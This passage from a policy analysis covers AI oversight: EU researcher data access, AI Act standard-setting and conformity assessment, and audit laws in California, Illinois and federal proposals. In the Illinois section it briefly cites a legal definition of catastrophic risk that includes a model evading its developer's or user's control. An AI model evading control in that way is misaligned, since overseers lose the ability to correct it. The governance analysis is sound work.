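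But enforcement is slow and selective. The Temu case took 19 months from opening to fine, and the X case took two years. By January 2026, according to KPMG, the Commission had sent 58 requests for information, which led to 15 investigations. In a given year, therefore, only the auditor will examine most duties at most services. Albert adds that the Commission must expect political retaliation from the United States when it acts against American companies.

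Researchers can also check platforms, and Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives them two ways to get data. They can ask a platform directly for data that is already public, such as posts and view counts. For internal data, they apply to a national regulator, which checks that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure and need it to study systemic risks. The regulator then sends the request to the platform. A vetted team could, for instance, measure how often a recommender system shows dieting videos to 14-year-olds before and after the company changes it, which no published audit has done.

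Researchers have struggled to get public data from platforms. Tech Policy Press reports that some could not get access at all because platforms interpret their duty to provide it in very different ways. The European Commission has secured binding commitments from AliExpress to maintain a data interface for researchers and supply customised datasets on request. An independent trustee will report to the Commission on the company's progress for five years.

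Researchers could not request platforms' internal data under the detailed rules until those rules came into force on 29 October 2025. KPMG found that platforms had received no such requests during the second audit period, so auditors could check only whether platforms had written procedures for handling them. Little seems to have been published since then on how many requests have succeeded or what the researchers learned. The argument that researchers will catch what auditors miss is therefore still mostly a prediction. National regulators could make it testable by publishing, for each platform, the number of requests, the time each one took and the reasons for every refusal.

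## European and international standards for AI: who writes the criteria

Auditors of the largest online platforms often declined to judge systemic risk, partly because the Digital Services Act doesn't specify what an adequate risk assessment contains. The EU's AI Act is similarly broad. It requires companies to deal with bias, inaccuracy and weak security in high-risk systems, but sets no limit on, for example, the gap in error rates between two groups. EU legislators left such details to two private bodies, the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardisation (CENELEC), which would write technical standards for companies to follow and assessors to check against.

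Since 1985, the EU has regulated products by limiting the law to "essential requirements" and leaving the technical detail to standards bodies. The European Commission explained this division of work in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The AI Act applies the same method to software that can affect people's fundamental rights as well as their safety.

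### From a request to a legal advantage

A standard gains legal weight in five steps:

1. The Commission requests standards on particular articles of a law. It sent CEN and CENELEC its first request on AI on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, and amended it in 2025. The amended request covers Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43, on subjects such as training data, human oversight and quality management.
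2. A committee writes the draft. CEN and CENELEC had set up a joint one for AI, called JTC 21, in June 2021.
3. Anyone can comment on the finished draft through a national standards body. The national bodies then vote on it.
4. The Commission compares the standard with the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.
5. A company that follows a cited standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities treat it as complying with the requirements the standard covers.

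Seven Commission officials follow the committee's work as observers. They explain the law to the experts but don't vote or write the text. In February 2025 about a dozen officials also reviewed every draft against a checklist. Among other things, they asked whether the wording left room for arbitrary choices and whether someone else could reproduce the tests. They found problems with the level of technical detail and how the standards fitted together. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard that doesn't match the law, but it can't rewrite technical content that does. After citation, a member state or the European Parliament can object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

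Following a standard remains voluntary. Suppose the company in the housing allowance example sells its fraud score in the EU and the score counts as high-risk. The company must look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and it has to decide which groups to compare, which data to use, and what to do about the higher rate of wrongful flags among people with irregular wages. A cited standard could settle some of these questions, and the company could rely on it if an authority later challenged its work. Without one, the company must devise its own method and defend it to officials who may prefer another.

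### Who checks the system before sale

A system can be high-risk under the Act for either of two reasons. It may be a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that normally needs outside assessment under one of the product laws listed in Annex I. Or its use may be listed in Annex III, which includes biometric systems such as face recognition.

The provider, the company that makes the system, must put it through a conformity assessment before selling it. Outside assessors are called notified bodies because a national authority designates them as competent and notifies the Commission. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, clarified who assesses what.

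| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Annex III use other than biometrics | The provider |
| Biometric system in Annex III | A notified body in some cases |
| Safety component of a product such as a medical device | Whoever the product law requires |
| Safety component of a machine | Whoever EU machinery law requires, under AI requirements due to apply by August 2028 |

Some of the product laws in the third row let manufacturers assess themselves if they have followed harmonised standards, which are written at the Commission's request. A manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can do this only if it has also applied standards covering all the AI Act's requirements for the system itself, or common specifications, which the Commission can write if standards are missing or inadequate. Neither these standards nor the common specifications exist yet. If that is still the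 case when the rules start to apply to these products in August 2028, every such manufacturer would need a notified body to carry out the assessment.

Notified bodies will also need time to prepare. Those already approved under product laws may assess AI for now if authorities have checked certain aspects of their competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The designation will specify the kinds of AI they may assess. The Commission will be responsible for any outside assessment the law requires for some systems, including those built by companies that also make the underlying general-purpose model.

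For most Annex III uses, the provider assesses its own system whether or not a standard exists. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, class this as internal auditing and argue that it needs outside scrutiny. They point out that the AI Act gives researchers and civil society no access to data, whereas the Digital Services Act gives access to vetted researchers. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can check a self-assessment by obtaining the provider's documentation through the market surveillance authority, but they first need a reason to suspect a particular system.

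A provider can also conclude that its system isn't high-risk, even though Annex III lists its use, because it poses no significant risk. New York employers make a similar decision about whether the city's audit law covers their hiring tools, and nobody else learns of it. Under the AI Act, the provider must write down its reasoning before sale and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus shortened the database entry but kept the duty to register. National authorities can demand the reasoning, so they could check a random sample of registered exemptions for weak ones.

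### What providers and deployers must write

Article 11 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to write technical documentation that shows how the system meets the Act's requirements. The documentation must clearly present the information that authorities and notified bodies need to check this, and Annex IV lists its minimum contents. Because it is written for officials and assessors, a provider has less reason to use it as marketing or leave out its methods than the vendors who filled in GovAI's public fact sheets. But Article 11 does not give buyers or journalists a right to read it.

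Smaller companies can use a simplified form, which the Commission must design and notified bodies must accept. Its value will depend on whether it requires specific figures, such as wrongful flags by group, or allows an answer like "high accuracy".

Some of GovAI's vendors couldn't describe the training data because another company had built the underlying model. The AI Act requires a provider and its suppliers to agree in writing what information and technical access the provider will get, though most suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt. The Omnibus also specified that when one company turns another's product into a high-risk system, the original provider must supply documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and allow access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by stating clearly that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk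 system. Large developers could put that statement in their standard terms, and smaller companies would then have to find another supplier or do without the information.

The fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 is a different document, written by the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. In the housing example, the software company knows the model's error rates, but only the agency knows that it plans to stop payments and how many families would then miss the rent.

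The Omnibus lets deployers reuse relevant parts of the data protection impact assessment that EU privacy law may already require of them. But an agency may paste in a careful account of how it protects income records and add little about rent arrears. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act, must produce a questionnaire to guide deployers. The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC doesn't cover Article 27, so the Office, a public body, will write the questions about people's rights instead of the standards committee. Canada's experience suggests that the Office should ask about the worst plausible harm separately, so that good answers on data security can't offset it.

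### Late standards and later deadlines

CEN and CENELEC were supposed to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026. The delay was partly excusable, because the Commission sent its first request before legislators had finished the Act and amended the request two years later.

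Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the citation of the first harmonised standard in the Official Journal on 19 October 2026, almost 41 months after the first request. The standard, EN 18286:2026, covers the provider's quality management system, which is the set of policies and procedures by which it runs its work. The other standards were still in development that month. A provider can therefore get a presumption of conformity for how it manages its work, but not yet for its system's data, accuracy or human oversight.

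Meanwhile, the Digital Omnibus, dated 8 July 2026, postponed the requirements themselves. It gives the missing standards as one of the reasons.

| Rules for high-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The new dates are fixed, so the rules will apply even if the standards are late again. But the postponement will have effects long after 2028 because of a grace period for systems already on the market. If a company sells one copy of a high-risk system to a private customer in November 2027, it can go on selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Postponing the Annex III rules therefore gives companies sixteen more months to launch systems without having to pass a conformity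 assessment. AI models change often, so many will lose the exemption fairly soon if authorities treat retraining as a significant change. Canada's experience isn't encouraging, since ordinary retraining may not count as a significant modification under its directive.

By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind chatbots. It refers their developers to a code of practice instead. Following the code can help a developer show that it complies, but only following a harmonised standard gives it the presumption of conformity.

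### International standards and what a certificate proves

A company that doesn't want to wait can use an international standard. ISO and the IEC, two international standards organisations, publish standards on AI management systems (ISO/IEC 42001), impact assessment (ISO/IEC 42005) and the bodies that certify organisations (ISO/IEC 42006). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers a voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

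ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for organisations, so a certificate is evidence of how a company manages its AI work, not of how well a particular model performs. The seller of the fraud score could deserve its certificate for having written procedures, trained staff and a manager responsible for fairness, while its model still wrongly flagged people with irregular wages far more often than others. Good management makes it more likely that someone at the company will notice and address the gap, but a buyer should still ask for the error rates.

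The European Commission considered using ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers to have a quality management system, but found it unsuitable because the standard and the Act differ in their concept of risk and in what the management system is meant to achieve. A company that thinks of risk as a threat to its own business will worry about being sued by claimants, while the Act is meant to protect the claimants' health, safety and rights. A company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 may be able to reuse many of its procedures, but it needs EN 18286 for the presumption of conformity.

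American states have also used standards in their laws. Colorado's AI act, as passed in 2024, rewarded adherence to a standard, and California plans standards for auditors. Such a reward encourages companies to adopt standards they might otherwise ignore. It also makes the content of those standards matter much more, because following a weak one brings the same legal advantage as following a strong one. The EU keeps some control over that content by reviewing each standard before citing it.

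### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies business lobbying, counted 143 members of JTC 21. It found that 55% represented companies or consultancies, 16% came from academia and 9% represented civil society, according to *Big tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*. The Commission, by contrast, cites a questionnaire that the committee's own inclusiveness group launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

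The two counts are closer than they seem. By the Observatory's figures, about 64 of the 143 members represented neither companies nor consultancies, and a majority would be 72. Reclassifying about eight consultants as independents would reverse the result. A questionnaire also covers only the people who answer it. Outsiders can't settle the matter because the committee's membership list doesn't give members' employers. Even the Commission officials with access to the committee's online platform can see only which national standards body appointed each expert.

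The number of participants is a poor measure of influence, because an engineer whose employer pays for months of meetings can draft more text than a volunteer who attends when she can. The EU tries to compensate by funding four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions in standard-setting. Together they receive an average of about €4.2 million a year for work on standards in all subjects. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The environmental organisation mostly just follows the work. A Commission evaluation found that such groups still struggle with the length and cost of the process and with a shortage of relevant skills.

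### Technical questions and value choices

The Commission defends industry's large role by arguing that turning a legal requirement into a technical specification takes people who know how companies build these systems, and that companies are the main users of the result. Both points are reasonable. Regulators know less than developers do, which is also why Coglianese and Crum prefer flexible rules for AI. A shared standard also helps companies sell across borders, because they can prepare one set of evidence for the whole EU, and national authorities are less likely to interpret the Act differently.

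Engineers are well placed to specify how to draw a test sample or protect a log from tampering, but they have no special authority to decide how much more often a model may wrongly flag people with irregular wages than people with steady ones. If a standard sets a maximum gap, a private committee has made that decision for the whole EU. If it only requires providers to measure the gap, each provider decides what is acceptable and, for most Annex III uses, checks its own compliance with the limit it chose. The Commission's review can't fully solve this problem, because the Act contains no figure to compare the standard with.

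The committee could specify how to measure a gap in error rates, and legislators or the Commission could decide for each use how large a gap is too large, and publish their reasons. Legislators sometimes make such choices themselves. In the Omnibus, they banned AI systems intended to produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A limit on the gap in error rates would be harder to agree on, and a single limit for all high-risk systems would make little sense, but setting one for a narrow use such as scoring benefit claims seems feasible.

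The record on AI doesn't support the common claim that standards bodies are also faster than legislatures. Public bodies were hardly faster, though. The Omnibus also cites late guidance, the absence of common specifications and the slow creation of national authorities as problems. In February 2026 the Commission still had no plans to write common specifications, but said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Drafting specifications now for the most important requirements, such as those on bias, would give companies something to follow if the committee missed another deadline.

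### Access to the text and to the committee's work

CEN and CENELEC hold the copyright in their standards and sell them through their national members. Someone who suspects that a high-risk system treated them unfairly might therefore have to pay to find out what its maker was supposed to have done.

In *Public.Resource.Org v Commission*, decided on 5 March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects. It ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosing the standards that two non-profit organisations had requested from the Commission. The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law, and considers a standard part of EU law once it is cited in the Official Journal. On that view, anyone should now be able to request EN 18286 from the Commission free of charge.

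The ruling does less for people who want to influence a standard. The Commission argues that drafts, minutes and lists of participants aren't part of EU law, and that it must refuse access to preparatory material because disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out in an April 2026 letter (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*) that the Court didn't decide whether the public interest extends to such documents. The public can comment on a finished draft, but can't see which alternatives the experts rejected or who argued against them.

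Corporate Europe Observatory had been asking for more openness since December 2024. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) called transparency a key principle of standard-setting and pointed to the committee's code of conduct. But under that code, participants who use information from outside the official minutes may not reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent. In May 2025 the Observatory requested the experts' affiliations and the minutes of one working group, and in July it complained to the Ombudsman. The Commission answered the request in late August, saying it held no documents showing the affiliations and didn't receive the minutes directly.

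Anjinho decided the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) finds no maladministration. It concludes that the Commission took concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account and that its review of their standards is meaningful. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make standard-setting more transparent, and made several suggestions.

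The Observatory wanted the Commission to apply the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that this would exclude AI companies and the knowledge they bring. That is a good argument against banning conflicts of interest, but it does not apply to disclosure, because a public list of the experts' employers and clients would exclude nobody. Such a list would also be unlikely to reduce sales of the standards, since customers buy them for the technical content.

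The Commission will soon request further standards, as the Omnibus requires, to help companies comply with the AI Act and the EU's product laws together. Its current request already makes CEN and CENELEC report every six months on how well they have involved small businesses and civil society. In the new request, the Commission could ask them to publish those reports and a list of their experts' affiliations.

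## California and Illinois create a trade of AI auditors

Illinois and California have set rules for AI audits without defining how safe a model has to be. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. In September California passed two laws on who may sell AI audits and how auditors must behave. The European Union began instead with the criteria for judging AI systems, most of which its standards committees are still writing.

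### Regulatory markets

California's scheme resembles the "regulatory markets" proposed by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their proposal, the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private companies to regulate. Each firm in the industry has to buy regulation from a licensed regulator, but can choose which one. The regulators compete for clients and decide how to reach the outcomes.

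Suppose a government allows self-driving cars one serious injury per 100 million kilometres. One private regulator might require extra sensors, while another might let its clients use cheaper cars but keep them off the road in heavy rain. The government counts the injuries caused by each regulator's clients and withdraws the licence of any regulator whose clients exceed the limit, so it doesn't have to judge either method.

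This plan keeps the flexibility of procedural oversight and adds a check on outcomes. Private regulators can also pay engineers more than most governments do, and can change their requirements without waiting for a legislature. But firms will choose a lenient regulator if they can, so the plan depends on whether the government can measure outcomes and act on them. The government can count car injuries, but laws about frontier AI are mainly concerned with catastrophes that haven't happened yet, which it can't count.

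The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, supported California's bills in similar terms. The state would set the outcomes, and accredited experts would verify whether AI systems achieved them.

### How SB 813 lost its legal shield

Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 began as a proposal on how long occupational therapists must keep patients' records, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which tracks the bill's successive versions. Legislators then replaced the whole text with a plan for private certifiers of AI.

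| Version | Who approves the private bodies | What the bodies do | Effect in an injury lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First on AI | Attorney General, for three years at a time | Certify models and applications | A certificate is a defence to liability |
| Second on AI | Attorney General | Certify models and applications | The court presumes that the developer took reasonable care |
| June 2026 | A state agency, using a new commission's criteria | Check systems against advanced state standards | No presumption |
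| Signed, 9 September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Assess risks by methods they propose themselves | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

Under the first AI version, a developer could have defeated a claim by proving that a designated body had certified the model at the time of the injury. Under the milder second version, a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, but the injured person could have tried to prove otherwise. People who sue for negligence usually have to prove carelessness already, so the presumption would have mattered most when there was little evidence or the company held nearly all of it.

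The law as signed calls the private bodies independent verification organisations, and developers do not have to hire one. The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish how auditors can apply to become verification organisations, the criteria they must meet, and the procedures for suspending them. This deadline covers only the rules, so the first organisation may start work after that date.

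The final law also gives the public less information about AI risks. The original version would have required certifiers to report each year on whether existing tests and safeguards were adequate for the risks they observed. The final law only requires verification organisations to report on their own methods, governance and funding, and any changes to their application.

Virginia passed such a law before California did. Its governor approved a framework for independent verification organisations on 8 April 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026).

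### For and against the shield

A voluntary scheme needs to give developers a reason to join, and protection from lawsuits is a strong one. A certifier can also demand changes before a model hurts anyone, whereas a court acts only afterwards, often years later. A developer that has done everything an expert certifier asked can reasonably complain if a jury decides, with hindsight, that it should have done more.

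The main objection is that the developer chooses and pays the certifier. Suppose a developer faces $50 million a year in injury claims. Careful safety work would prevent half the injuries, and minimal work would prevent none. A certificate would spare the developer 80% of the claims it would otherwise pay.

| Yearly cost to the developer, $ million | Careful work | Minimal work |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work | 20 | 2 |
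| Claims paid without a shield | 25 | 50 |
| **Total without a shield** | **45** | **52** |
| Claims paid with a shield | 5 | 10 |
| **Total with a shield** | **25** | **12** |

Without the shield, careful work costs the developer $7 million less than minimal work, but with the shield it costs $13 million more, as long as some certifier will accept minimal work. The developer then hires that certifier, and twice as many people are hurt as under careful work. If the state keeps lenient certifiers out of the market, the developer can get the shield only by working carefully. It will do so, because careful work with the shield costs $25 million, less than any of its other options.

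The figures are invented, but they show that the case for a shield depends on how well the state can recognise a lenient certifier. California has no experience of doing this and hasn't yet published its criteria. In employment law, judges came to accept symbolic compliance as evidence that employers had obeyed the law, and courts could come to treat a certificate the same way. Lawsuits also force companies to hand over internal documents, so the public would know less if a shield discouraged people from suing.

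The legislature was therefore right to drop the shield for now, though developers have much less reason to hire a verification organisation without it. Some may still hire one to reassure customers or insurers. If a few years of repeated audits showed the organisations were reliable, the state could reconsider a limited presumption.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a February bill, would have shielded frontier developers from liability for critical harms without requiring an audit. Developers would have qualified by publishing a safety protocol and a transparency report, provided they hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A careless developer could have qualified without anyone checking whether it followed its protocol. The audit law that Illinois passed a few months later has no such shield.

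### A register of auditors

California's second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the text as signed. By 1 January 2029 the Government Operations Agency must open a public register of AI auditors, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law.

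Under AB 1405, an auditor that registers must list its certifications, the laws it audits under and the standards it applies, and must explain any claims it makes about the accuracy of its methods. Its reports must describe each problem found, what would fix it, and anything the auditor could not examine. It must keep its evidence for ten years. A second auditor could use that evidence to recheck old work, though the bill doesn't require anyone to do so.

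The agency can register an auditor without testing whether the auditor is competent, so registration isn't accreditation. AB 1405 requires the people on an audit to have the necessary skills between them, but lets the auditing firm decide whether they do. The agency can adopt further professional standards and could use that power to introduce a test.

Legislators loosened the rules on employment while the bill was before them.

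| Situation | Earlier version | As signed |
|---|---|---|
| An auditor wants a job with the company she audits | She must wait 12 months after the audit | She may not seek, negotiate for or accept one during the audit |
| The company used to employ the auditor | No audit within 12 months | The firm may not assign someone who, in the past 12 months, had a significant part there in the work under audit |

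Under the final text, an auditor could sign her report on a Friday and start work at the audited company on Monday, provided the two had not discussed the job before she finished. An outsider would find it hard to prove that they had. One argument for the change is that few people understand the safety of frontier models, and a year's ban on such moves might put some of them off auditing. The state could keep the looser rule but require auditors to disclose any job they take with an audited company within two years. Anyone could then see whether lenient auditors were hired more often than strict ones.

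Other, firmer rules bar an auditor from evaluating a system or process that it designed or ran for the client, and from having a financial or business interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as such an interest, so the audited company can still choose and pay its auditor, an arrangement that produced false pollution reports in Gujarat. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence standards instead, and California's accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

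The agency may investigate when it receives a complaint, but New York's experience with hiring software suggests that complaints will be rare. California's auditors give their reports to the company they audit, which has little reason to complain about a favourable one. The auditor's employees are more likely to know of false work, and AB 1405 protects them if they report it. The agency would probably learn more by choosing a few audits at random each year and having someone else examine the evidence.

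### Auditors without agreed standards

California law requires few organizations to hire the AI auditors that the registry will govern. *SB 813* (2026), a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists several AI bills that once contained audit requirements, on subjects including health care and companion chatbots. None had become law with the requirement intact. Two chatbot bills that would require yearly audits were still before the legislature.

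The committee's explanation draws partly on an industry letter against AB 1405, in which the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called the AI auditing trade "virtually non-existent". They wrote that the trade lacked agreed audit procedures, rules of professional conduct, and the resources for complex audits. They also argued that an audit is of little use unless companies, courts and the public have clear standards for evaluating it.

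The complaint is largely accurate. New York's bias auditors disagreed on how to divide one rate by another even with a formula to follow, and auditors have no formula for deciding whether a company's tests for biological weapons risk are good enough.

Business groups also opposed the commission that would have written the standards. In the June version of SB 813, its seven members would have set a minimum standard for complying with state law and an advanced standard for developers that went well beyond it. The Chamber objected that seven people could not have expertise in medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI, whereas established standards bodies can draw on thousands of specialists. TechNet, a trade association, warned of conflicting state standards, pointing to proposals in Ohio and Connecticut.

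The Chamber's concern about expertise is reasonable, although working groups of outside specialists could have supplied much of what was needed, and the bill already provided for some. The Chamber's preferred alternative is slow, as the European Union's wait for AI standards shows. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argued that a permanent commission could at least revise its standards as the technology changed, which a legislature would struggle to do.

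The final law has no commission and no state-written standards. Instead, the Government Operations Agency must consider existing standards when it sets criteria for verification organisations, and consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. AB 1405 tells auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". If industry's letter is right that few are available, auditors will write many of the standards themselves, one client at a time, and later audits may follow the first large ones.

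### What Illinois requires

Illinois passed SB 315 without waiting for standards. The House approved it by 110 votes to none and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including later fine-tuning. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion calculations a second, would need almost four months to do that many. The heaviest duties, including the audit, apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A young company with a very powerful model and few customers would be exempt from those duties.

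From 1 January 2028, each large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document explaining how the developer manages catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

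The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, how it responds, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use. The Act lets the developer set its own policy on each topic.

The audit starts on the same date, or 90 days after a company first becomes a large developer if that is later. The main rules are these:

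1. **Who may audit.** The auditor must have shown that it is competent and must have access to people with expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.
2. **What the auditor may see.** The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It can make the auditor read them on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying.
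3. **What the auditor reports.** The report states whether the developer has substantially complied, describes and explains any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail. It also covers the auditor's methods, staff and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs it.
4. **What the public sees.** Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency.

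The developer makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, and must describe and justify each one as far as those concerns permit. Officials also receive the redacted copy, so they may be unable to tell whether a missing passage contained a trade secret or an embarrassing finding. The auditor could resolve this with almost no extra work by stating in the published report whether she agreed with the redactions.

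The Act also sets no date for finishing an audit. A developer that hired its auditor in December 2028 might not have a report to publish until well into 2029.

The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to commission the audit, making false statements about compliance, and failing to follow the company's own framework. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the leading developers it is a far smaller share. A company may worry more about the published finding that it broke its safety promises than about the fine. People harmed by a model can't sue under the Act, but they keep their rights under other laws.

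### Three states, one audit

Illinois copied much of its law from California's SB 53, passed in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) compares the three laws.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations used in training | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶, at a cost above $100 million | Over 10²⁶ |
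| Revenue for the heaviest duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| People killed or injured in a "catastrophe" | More than 50 | 100 | More than 50 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |

California and New York rely on what developers publish and the serious incidents they report. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required each large developer to have an outside auditor check every year whether it followed its own safety protocol, but legislators removed that requirement.

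Lawmakers who regulate AI too early may lock in bad rules, but waiting may leave the public exposed. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check their claims. Selbst similarly defends impact assessments as a record for regulators.

Without an audit, outsiders can verify only a small part of what a framework says. If a company promises to repeat its weapons tests whenever it fine-tunes a model, readers can see the promise but not the test log. An incident report may reveal that the company skipped the tests, but only after something has gone wrong. The main advantage of the Illinois law over the other two is that an auditor can ask for the log every year.

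The Illinois law will have effects outside the state, because a company can hardly follow one safety framework for users in Chicago and another for everyone else, and because the auditor's report will be online. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that California, New York and Illinois have in effect set a national standard. Illinois has also tried to protect its audit requirement from weaker federal rules. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains that a developer can meet its duties in Illinois by complying with federal rules that the state has designated as equivalent. Unlike the other two states, Illinois may designate only rules that include independent audits.

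### The White House accord and a draft bill in Congress

No federal law requires AI developers to undergo safety audits, but six companies have promised them. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) reported in September that Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight.

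The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
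| End of December 2026 | Say publicly how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board review compliance |

If the companies keep to these dates, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires them. But Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes that the accord isn't binding. It also sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. Illinois could hardly treat a voluntary promise as equivalent to the audit it requires.

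The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because each company is due to hire an auditor a month before it has minimum standards for the auditor to check. The auditor could begin with the company's existing safety policies, but the company may also ask for help writing the new standards. An auditor that helped write them would be judging its own work, which AB 1405 will forbid in California. The companies could avoid the problem by publishing their auditors' contracts, or at least a description of the tasks.

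Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a June 2026 discussion draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would make audits compulsory for large frontier developers. According to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license independent verification organisations, set their qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, and suspend those that broke the rules. These developers would have to retain a licensed organisation twice a year and give it prompt access to staff, records and unredacted documents. The Center would receive the results and could refer violations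 to the Attorney General.

This comes closer to a regulatory market than California's final law does, because developers would have to buy the service and the government would license the sellers. It still lacks a measurable outcome that would let the government tell a good verifier from a lenient one, but the Center would see every verifier's results and could investigate a verifier that never found a fault.

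If Congress passed such a law and left state laws in force, Illinois could accept the federal audit in place of its own, as long as the federal requirements were at least substantially equivalent.

### Does the audit test safety or only consistency?

In Illinois, the auditor checks whether the developer has a framework that covers the required topics, follows it, and has met the Act's publication requirements. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether the framework is good enough.

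Suppose two companies test how much their new models help untrained people make a dangerous virus. The first has promised in its framework to hold back any model that raises these people's success rate by more than 10 percentage points, while the second has set its limit at 20. Both models raise it by 15 points, and both companies release them. The auditor has to report the first company for breaking its framework, and the state can fine it. The second company passes, although its model is just as dangerous. The first company's lawyers will probably advise it to raise its limit to 20 the next year.

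Google's privacy assessors had the same problem when they measured the company against its own goals. The Illinois audit is stronger in some respects, because the Act prescribes the topics and requires the auditor to assess whether the people responsible for safety have real authority. A developer that materially changes its framework must also publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so researchers and journalists could see that the limit had moved from 10 to 20 and question the change.

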